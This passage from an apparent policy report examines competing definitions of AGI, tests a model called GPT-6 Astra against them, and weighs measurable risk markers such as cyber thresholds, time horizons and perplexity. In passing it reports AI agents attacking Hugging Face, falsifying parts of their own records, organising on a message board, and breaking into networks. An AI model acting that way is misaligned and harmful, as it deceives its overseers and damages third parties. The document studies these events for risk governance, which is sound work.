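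The difficulty varies by subject because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a simple program can verify a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is written in a suitable form. People might therefore still be able to measure a superintelligent system's mathematical ability long after they could no longer judge its advice on foreign policy. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the human ceiling because it doesn't refer to people, but nobody can compute it.

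### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because informed people disagree about whether it is AGI. At its launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He later wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from Astra or from the model before or after it, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. So vague a claim is hard to test, and it is somewhat easier to test the model against definitions of AGI.

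**Learning new skills.** ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and could compress long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
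|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard set-up and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. Keeping the hidden reasoning mattered more than the effort setting. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard set-up by 34 points.

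Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored, and TNW admits that it did so too. But Sol's score came from the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI had also tested Sol with retained reasoning and compression, and it scored 38.3 percent. Astra is a large improvement on either comparison, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 7.8 and 99.9.

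There is a fair case for both scores. ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test that way. In favour of the other score, the people who set the human baseline could keep their train of thought from one move to the next. Live Science reports that many researchers object to the Provider Adapter because rival developers cannot use it. Before Astra's launch, Chollet had used a different criterion. He accepted general settings that were available to all of a company's customers and were not made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but ruled out software built to solve the benchmark.

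Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

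Astra has come close to passing ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, Chollet's organisation, does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize's position is a sensible reading of Chollet's definition, which covers any skill a human can learn, not just games of this kind.

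**Economically valuable work.** OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses tasks from real occupations, is the closest thing to a direct check on the definition in the company's charter. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Results on other tests are mixed. 吴 lists 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks), and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench (tasks resembling real office processes). 吴 concludes that Astra does best when the rules are clear and the answers are easy to check.

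These scores are evidence against the claim that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, as the charter's definition requires, but they don't settle the question. None of the tests covers a representative sample of that work, and a score of 41.4 percent is hard to interpret without an office worker's score on the same tasks.

The survey milestone of high-level machine intelligence requires machines to be better and cheaper at every task, so one failure rules it out. Astra fails on cost in ARC-AGI-3, where its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players the equivalent of about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. The $18,817 would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games, which is probably far more than the test contains. Full automation of labor, another survey milestone, is equally strict, and Astra's office scores make it very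 unlikely that machines could already do every occupation better and more cheaply.

DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels of AGI predates Astra by three years, and Astra has no known official rating. It surely outperforms the ChatGPT of 2023 at many tasks. Whether it matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks depends on which tasks are listed, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether it qualifies as "Competent AGI".

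**Ten cognitive domains.** Astra has no known score here either, and its score cannot be worked out from ARC-AGI-3, because the games do not test hearing or general knowledge. Its most interesting result would be for storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. Astra did far better when it kept its reasoning during a game, but that is different from learning something and remembering it in a new conversation days later.

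Nobody can compute Astra's universal intelligence. Astra does not meet any of the definitions of superintelligence, because it still fails a large share of the tasks in tests of ordinary computer and office work.

Marcus is the best-known dissenter. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and its ARC-AGI-3 result great, but not proof of AGI. He expected problems with open-ended, real-world tasks and noted that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had been able to try Astra early. When Huang made his announcement three days later, Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Business Today, Marcus said Astra met only one or two points of his own ten-point definition.

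Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the opposite view and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, but in this dispute he used ten requirements from a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. Forrester thinks several of these look more like tests of superintelligence. That criticism has some force, because the list includes a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, which hardly any well-educated adult could make. But Marcus is right that Huang gave no definition, and Astra has no known score on the definition Forrester would prefer Marcus to use.

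### One word for several quantities

Better evidence about Astra would settle some of this. If OpenAI published a GDPval score, for example, people would have more evidence for arguing about the charter's definition. But Aguilera Briones argues that evidence alone cannot settle whether Astra is AGI, because the definitions measure different things. DeepMind's levels measure performance, Hendrycks's score measures a profile of abilities, and Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. Similarly, even with accurate measurements, two people may never agree on whether a village is remote if one means its distance from a city and the other means how few visitors it gets.

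Aguilera Briones tests this with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. He put the claim together from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and considers it under five kinds of definition, using evidence from that period.

| Kind of definition | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Yes, if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
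| Economic work | Unclear without evidence that AI can replace workers widely |
| DeepMind's levels | No, the models it rated were "Emerging" |
| Ten cognitive domains | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No, the best entry in a 2025 ARC competition scored 24 percent |

The claim uses the standard from Hendrycks's definition, a well-educated adult, but applies it only to tasks the speaker chooses. By that test, a pocket calculator outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks if the speaker chooses only arithmetic problems.

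Aguilera Briones also rates each kind of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, including whether people could agree on the result of a test and whether the definition states which humans it means. None is rated high on all five. He chose the definitions, invented the criteria and gave the ratings by himself, and he says that others still need to check them. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made the verdict in the table's last row much less certain, though the definitions still don't all agree.

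One possible defence of the term is that different tests often measure the same thing. People who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. AI may be similar to some extent. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of Hendrycks's ten domain scores rose, three stayed the same and none fell. But two models from one company are thin evidence. GPT-5 also scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination hardly ever seen in healthy adults, so its mathematical ability was no guide to its memory.

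In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues urge AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They argue that the disagreement over what counts as AGI is partly about values, because defining intelligence involves choosing which abilities matter. Hendrycks and colleagues give mental speed the same 10 points as mathematics, but a hospital, an army and a school might each have good reasons to choose different weights, and no experiment could show which of them was right. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to name specific goals and accept that different groups will pursue different ones. They also warn that talk of AGI creates an illusion that everyone is working towards the same thing.

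Companies also have an interest in how AGI is defined. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can announce that it has arrived, which can affect investment, contracts and regulation. The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI gave both companies a reason to care about when AGI was declared, regardless of what their models could do. According to 吴, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an extremely vague term.

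### Acting on a vague word

A vague word can still be useful, especially when it clearly does or doesn't apply to the cases people are discussing. Nobody can say exactly how many trees make a forest, but people still protect forests and plan for forest fires. No system that existed in 2015 met any serious definition of AGI, so people could discuss preparing for AGI without settling what it was. Astra is a harder case because it meets some definitions but not others, and the word has become less useful just as more people want to know whether it applies.

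How precise a definition of AGI needs to be depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones's criteria are for public rulings on whether AGI has arrived, and he accepts that other purposes would need different ones. Researchers who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate a good deal of vagueness. People who want to trigger precautions early can accept a definition that sometimes applies too soon, just as a smoke alarm that reacts to burnt toast is still worth having.

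Sarma and colleagues provide some support for using the term "AGI" in planning. They find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions, so someone who has not chosen one can still learn that experts now expect rapid progress sooner than they did before. They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk, even when they use the same definition.

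They advise treating AGI as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. The planners prepare for the war without waiting for everyone to agree on how likely it is or exactly which events would count as its start. A government could likewise plan separately for AI that can do most office work and AI that can do most scientific research, describing each scenario in enough detail that nobody needs to decide whether to call it AGI. A contract or ban that uses the term does require that decision, because a judge or regulator will eventually have to rule on whether a particular system qualifies.

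## What can be measured instead of AGI

A town on a flood plain can prepare for high water without agreeing on the exact meaning of "flood", as long as it has a gauge upstream. Anyone can read the gauge, the water rises there hours before it reaches the town, a higher reading means a worse flood, and nobody gains by reporting the wrong level. A marker for AI risk needs the same four properties:

- **Observable:** two careful people looking at the same evidence get the same reading.
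- **Early:** the reading changes while there is still time to prevent the harm.
- **Tied to the danger:** a higher reading means more danger, and a lower one means less.
- **Hard to game:** a company cannot change the reading without also changing the danger.

"AGI has arrived" does badly on all four criteria. Informed people disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI even when looking at the same scores. Jensen Huang's announcement came late, in September 2026, after Gemini had broken into three companies and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A yes-or-no marker cannot track further increases in danger once the answer is yes. A company can also declare AGI sooner by choosing an easier definition.

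### Dangers that can come before AGI

Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition, because a system that falls short of general intelligence can still pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion. Their argument requires only that a particular harm take fewer abilities than AGI. For example, an agent can break into a network without understanding speech, an ability that counts towards the score in *A Definition of AGI*. The incidents of 2026 support the argument for hacking. The evidence for biology is weaker, since the chatbots of mid-2025 helped novices only modestly in the laboratory, if at all.

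Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that people often run together when they predict AGI:

1. **Capability exists.** A system can do something for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
2. **Deployment.** Companies build the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
3. **Society changes.** The effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries become large enough to measure.

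A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because AGI could exist for years before it has a major effect on jobs. American factories, for example, began to use electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI.

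The right stage to watch depends on the risk, so a single date for the arrival of AGI would be too late for some risks and too early for others. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to respond when a dangerous capability exists, and policy on jobs to respond to effects that economists can observe. The three kinds of risk in a register start at different stages. An agent can do harm while its developer is still testing it, but most criminals must first be able to use or steal the model. Application risk begins when an organisation starts using the system.

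RAND has seen how the definition of AGI affects advice in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which people play senior US officials during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. The players first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks the government for support.

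The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the lead over China in return for an understanding with it.

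RAND had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven. Each exercise lasted two hours, so the average was about 13 players. RAND's account does not show that the definitions caused the advice. The players brought their own definitions, and someone who already feared China might prefer a definition that makes reaching AGI first decisive. The exercises are better evidence of a practical problem. The players had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they could not tell from the word "AGI" what its system could do.

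### Thresholds for specific dangers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks based on specific abilities. The developer names a danger, describes how capable a model would have to be to create it, and tests whether new models reach that threshold. A model that does needs stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI defines a capability as High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and as Critical if it could create unprecedented new ones. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

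In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, made Astra the first model with this designation. Outside evidence supports the decision, since Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in every completed run.

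The tests can give some warning before a model crosses a threshold. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Three months later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

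Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats the ability to do AI research autonomously as a key threshold. A weakness of any fixed threshold is that knowing only whether a model crossed it can leave out the more worrying part of an assessment. Anthropic's judgement on biology is an example. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

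The companies also set their own thresholds, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. In risk management, an organisation usually decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to update it. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a new threshold is better or only more convenient for OpenAI unless the company also reports how Astra would have rated under the old framework.

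Someone also has to decide in advance what must happen when a model crosses a capability threshold. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

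### Training compute

Regulators can avoid judging abilities by counting the arithmetic that goes into a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, unless its developer shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For the usual kind of language model, a rough formula is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

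where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it just over the line.

Training compute is the earliest of the markers, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It is also fairly objective, at least for anyone with access to the company's records. But Sarma and colleagues call it crude, because the same amount of computing power can produce models with very different abilities. They treat it as a supplement to other measures, and warn that developers may game the threshold and that outsiders often cannot check the inputs.

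Better training methods make the compute threshold even less useful. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, which is far below the European threshold, and it would be just as dangerous. The largest models are already well above the threshold. Sevilla and Roldán, in a 2024 analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. After three years at that rate, leading models would use 64 to 125 times as much, and the threshold could no longer distinguish between them.

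Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its hidden reasoning between requests, although its training was the same in both set-ups.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on them and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

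chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1 and h is 12 hours, the model completes 80 percent of three-hour tasks but only a third of 24-hour ones.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

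METR's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol in June clearly showed the limits of the method. It gave values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for the same model, and METR did not regard them as robust. They range from little more than a working day to almost seven 40-hour weeks. If the values double roughly every four months, the pace Anthropic gave that month, the lowest and highest are about a year and a half of progress apart.

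Such a spread arises easily when a model can do nearly every task in the test. Suppose the 20 longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and k is 1.

| 16-hour tasks completed | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 24 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 64 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 304 hours |

Seven tasks account for the difference between a result of three eight-hour days and one of more than seven working weeks. If testers disagree about whether a few runs count as successes, perhaps because the model cheated, that disagreement can affect the result more than any real change in the model.

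This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the horizon as a trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol is far from that point if its horizon is 11.3 hours, close to it if the horizon is 71 hours, and well past it if the horizon is 270 hours.

The 50 percent horizon is more informative about leverage risk than about application risk. A success rate of 50 percent is good enough for a thief, who can try five times and have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. The same rate would be useless to a benefits agency, which needs nearly every decision to be right the first time. For either kind of risk, the horizon does not measure whether an agent will stay within its instructions.

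### How well a model predicts text

METR needs ever longer tasks to keep up with better models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that needs no tasks at all. Before developers teach a language model to hold a conversation or reason at length, they train it to predict the next token in a text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it does this:

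log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models did not see in training.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and exceed it only once they can monitor and understand their models well enough. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety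 Limits*.

Developers can measure perplexity before a model has any tools or users, but it tracks danger less well. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki admits it misses advances made after early training, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity values hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which a regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed.

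Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into different tokens and train on different data. Microsoft showed that it is possible when it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. But companies can train on a sample they can see, deliberately or not. Keeping the sample secret would protect the measure from gaming, but an independent body would have to run the test.

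### The share of AI research done by AI

Pachocki worries that AI will soon find better ways to train AI. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains in capability. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The available figures come from developers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. The two figures are very different, and neither measures how much Claude speeds up the research.

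Suppose people do the remaining work at their old speed and AI does its share instantly. The most that research can then speed up is

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s),

where s is the share of the work that AI does.

| Share done by AI | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A rise from 26 to 50 percent matters less here than one from 90 to 99, so a steadily rising share could seem harmless until quite late. The formula's ceiling is too low if people move to the work that AI cannot do, or if AI runs useful experiments that nobody had time for otherwise. It is too high if AI's work takes time or needs a lot of checking. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

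Even defining AI's share of the work is hard. Language models did the primary drafting of Sarma and colleagues' own report, while people gave them outlines, checked every reference and removed errors, including citations of papers that did not exist. AI did most of the work measured by word count, but almost none measured by substantive decisions. An AI company could choose either method, and could have reasons to report a high share to investors or a low one to regulators.

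Sarma and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a standard way to measure this. Each company may hesitate to be the first to disclose its figures, because they could help competitors or attract regulators. Without them, outsiders could only guess from indirect signs, which would be far less reliable, so this may be the most useful measure that outsiders do not yet have.

### Two rules and the record of 2026

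The events of 2026 allow a comparison between two rules a government might have adopted at the start of the year. The first requires stronger precautions once experts broadly agree that AGI exists. The second requires them once OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity, and stricter ones once it rates a model Critical.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Rule based on agreement about AGI | Rule based on OpenAI's cyber levels |
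|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | No action | Precautions begin |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No action | No new action |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | No action | Early warning |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | No action | Stricter precautions begin |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra | No action | Stricter precautions in place |
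| 6 September | Huang says AGI has arrived | Experts disagree, so no action | No new action |

The cyber rule would have given the government five months before the attack on Hugging Face and two days before Astra's release. The warning in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) would have added more than three weeks to those two days. Under the AGI rule, the government would not have responded to any of these events.

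A looser AGI rule, triggered by any prominent claim that AGI exists, would have started precautions sooner, in March, four months before the Hugging Face attack. Huang said that month that AGI existed, by the standard of an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. But the better timing would have been luck, since his claim had nothing to do with hacking, and anyone famous enough could have triggered the rule.

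The cyber rule had an obvious gap in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Its framework required safeguards for High models before release, so neither the High nor the Critical safeguards were required during the dangerous period of internal testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. A government could have closed the gap by applying its February precautions to internal tests.

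OpenAI's ratings also apply only to OpenAI's models. A government relying on them would have learned nothing about Gemini's break-ins in May or the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached. It could add other developers' thresholds, but the companies define their levels differently. A cyber rating also would not have covered persuasion or wrong decisions on benefits.

Acting early has a downside too. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so the first set of restrictions might have proved unnecessary and kept a useful tool from people who defend networks. That harm seems small compared with missing the whole year, though a government that got several such warnings in a row might begin to ignore them.

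Sarma and colleagues are wary of rules that prescribe an automatic response, and would instead use indicators to prompt a fresh assessment. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. OpenAI's behaviour in August is a partial counterexample, because the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical threshold contributed to changes in the company's safety practices. The Hugging Face attack also contributed, so nobody can say how much effect the threshold would have had alone.

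### Uneven abilities and dangers nobody listed

Specific thresholds suit AI partly because its abilities are uneven. A system might write code like an expert but fail at simple reasoning about physical objects. Researchers call this a "jagged frontier". Sarma and colleagues cite *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (November 2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, for the possibility that abilities will stay uneven instead of developing into general competence.

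An overall score can hide a danger when a system's abilities are uneven. For example, a system that scores 5 out of 10 on each of ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 10 on five of them, including hacking, and 0 on the rest, but only the second is expert-level at hacking. A definition of AGI that requires every ability can also miss this danger, because the second system's zeros would disqualify it even though a cyberattack may depend mainly on its strongest ability.

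Sarma and colleagues reply that jaggedness does not make AGI meaningless. If AGI means doing every task at the level of a human expert, a jagged system has not reached it yet. But progress becomes hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it implies that the distance to AGI is a poor guide to present danger.

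The best argument for keeping a general notion of capability is that a list of thresholds can only cover dangers somebody thought to list. OpenAI's framework, for example, names several areas beyond its three tracked ones that OpenAI was still studying and had not given thresholds, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something very like undermining safeguards when they falsified parts of their own records. The framework had at least named that danger, but it did not list hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board at all.

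The rules for listing a capability make such gaps likely. According to The Decoder, a capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. This keeps the framework practical, but it also excludes a danger until somebody has worked out how to test for it. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through other policies, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list in September 2025. Two companies with similar models can evidently disagree about which known dangers to list.

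Time horizons and perplexity are general measures that each cover more than one danger, and a large improvement in either is a reason to look for abilities that nobody has tested. Using them this way doesn't require anyone to declare that AGI exists. A developer could commit to a fixed period of testing after each such improvement, with testers free to look beyond the listed thresholds, though they might still miss something. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities once log-perplexity falls to around 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

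## The case for tracking all AI risks together

Testers can measure an AI's hacking, biology and persuasion abilities well separately, but someone still has to decide whether to review the results together. An organisation faces the same choice with its risk register, where it could put wrong benefit decisions, criminal hacking and AI agents that disobey instructions on one list or keep a list for each. There are four main arguments for one list: these harms all belong to the same subject, some share causes, small ones may add up to a catastrophe, and a single policy can often reduce several.

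Tracking AI risks together can mean putting them on one list, making the same people responsible for them, or rating them on one severity scale. A single list can cover risks that different people are responsible for, and the same people can be responsible for all the risks without agreeing how many wrongly refused benefits are as bad as one death. An argument for a shared list may therefore give no reason to share responsibility or a severity scale.

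### One field for every harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety by its purpose. In their view, a research project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Someone who studies biased hiring software and someone who studies whether a superintelligent system would seek power would then be colleagues. The argument runs roughly as follows:

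1. A good definition of AI safety should explain why its typical research projects belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm.
2. What those projects have in common is that they aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
3. People reduce harm most effectively when they choose projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, whatever kind of harm it is.
4. So AI safety should cover every harm from AI systems, from biased decisions to attacks by autonomous agents.

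The second premise is about explanation. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, or who use human feedback to improve its behaviour, mostly experiment on current systems, and their methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition of AI safety limited to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of this work. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical arguments such as Carlsmith's.

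To support the third premise, they compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The last two exclude some useful projects without comparing them with others. For example, two teams might run almost the same experiment on a current model, but only one says that the results will help control future systems. The second community would count only that team's work as safety research, even if both experiments were equally good.

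Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from this that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places. They also want both groups to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

One worry is that a field broad enough to include both biased hiring and human extinction sets no priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the field should prioritize whatever work prevents the most harm, and they suspect that this is not work on catastrophes. The field does have limits, since it excludes work that aims at something other than reducing harm, such as justice for people whom AI has already harmed or new forms of political representation.

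That reply is right in principle, but it depends on estimates of merit. Suppose $10 million could either prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals of benefits a year or halve the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 10 million people. If that chance is now one in 10,000 a year, halving it would save 500 lives a year on average. If the true chance could be 100 times higher or lower, the average could be anywhere from 5 to 50,000 lives a year. Even people who agreed on how bad a wrongful refusal is couldn't rank the two projects with confidence.

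The third premise is almost true by definition for people who can estimate merit accurately, but others may favour whatever is easiest to measure, which will usually be harm from existing systems. A separate budget for catastrophes protects against that bias, although someone still has to decide its size.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is also about a field of research, which has a different purpose from a register. They give a good reason to allow any AI harm onto the register, but not to put one official in charge of all of them. A register built on their definition might even omit the Nevada senator's objection that appellants never consented to having an AI system handle their cases, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that questions about power and legitimacy mostly fall outside the language of harm reduction.

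### Harms with a common cause

Two officials can each estimate one risk correctly and still badly misjudge the two risks together. Suppose an AI developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious security failure this year. Criminals could exploit the failure to steal a model and use it to attack a hospital (a leverage risk). An AI agent could also exploit it to leave its test environment and break into another company (an agentic risk). Each harm has a 40 percent chance of happening if the failure occurs and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. The two harms are otherwise independent.

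The chance of each harm is

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.049, or 4.9 percent,

and the chance of both is

0.10 × 0.40² + 0.90 × 0.01² = 0.016, or 1.6 percent.

If the officials kept separate lists and assumed the harms were independent, they would multiply 4.9 percent by 4.9 percent and get only 0.24 percent.

| | With the common cause | If the harms were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | 4.9% | 4.9% |
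| Agent break-in | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| At least one of them | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Both | 1.6% | 0.24% |

The officials would slightly overestimate the chance of a bad year but underestimate the chance of a very bad one by a factor of almost seven. This matters if two harms do more damage together than in different years, perhaps because the same experts have to respond to both. If each harm alone costs $1 billion but both together cost $5 billion, the expected loss is about $146 million a year, but the officials would estimate it at $105 million.

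They would also respond badly to the first incident. Once an agent has broken into another company, the chance of a hospital attack in the same year rises from 4.9 percent to 33 percent, because the break-in is strong evidence of a security failure. The official responsible for hospitals should hear about the break-in that day.

Separate budgets can also prevent a worthwhile repair. Suppose a $30 million repair would halve the chance of the security failure. Each harm would then have a 2.95 percent chance, saving each official an expected $19.5 million a year, before counting the extra cost of both harms happening at once. Neither official would pay for the repair alone, although together they would save $39 million.

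The general argument is:

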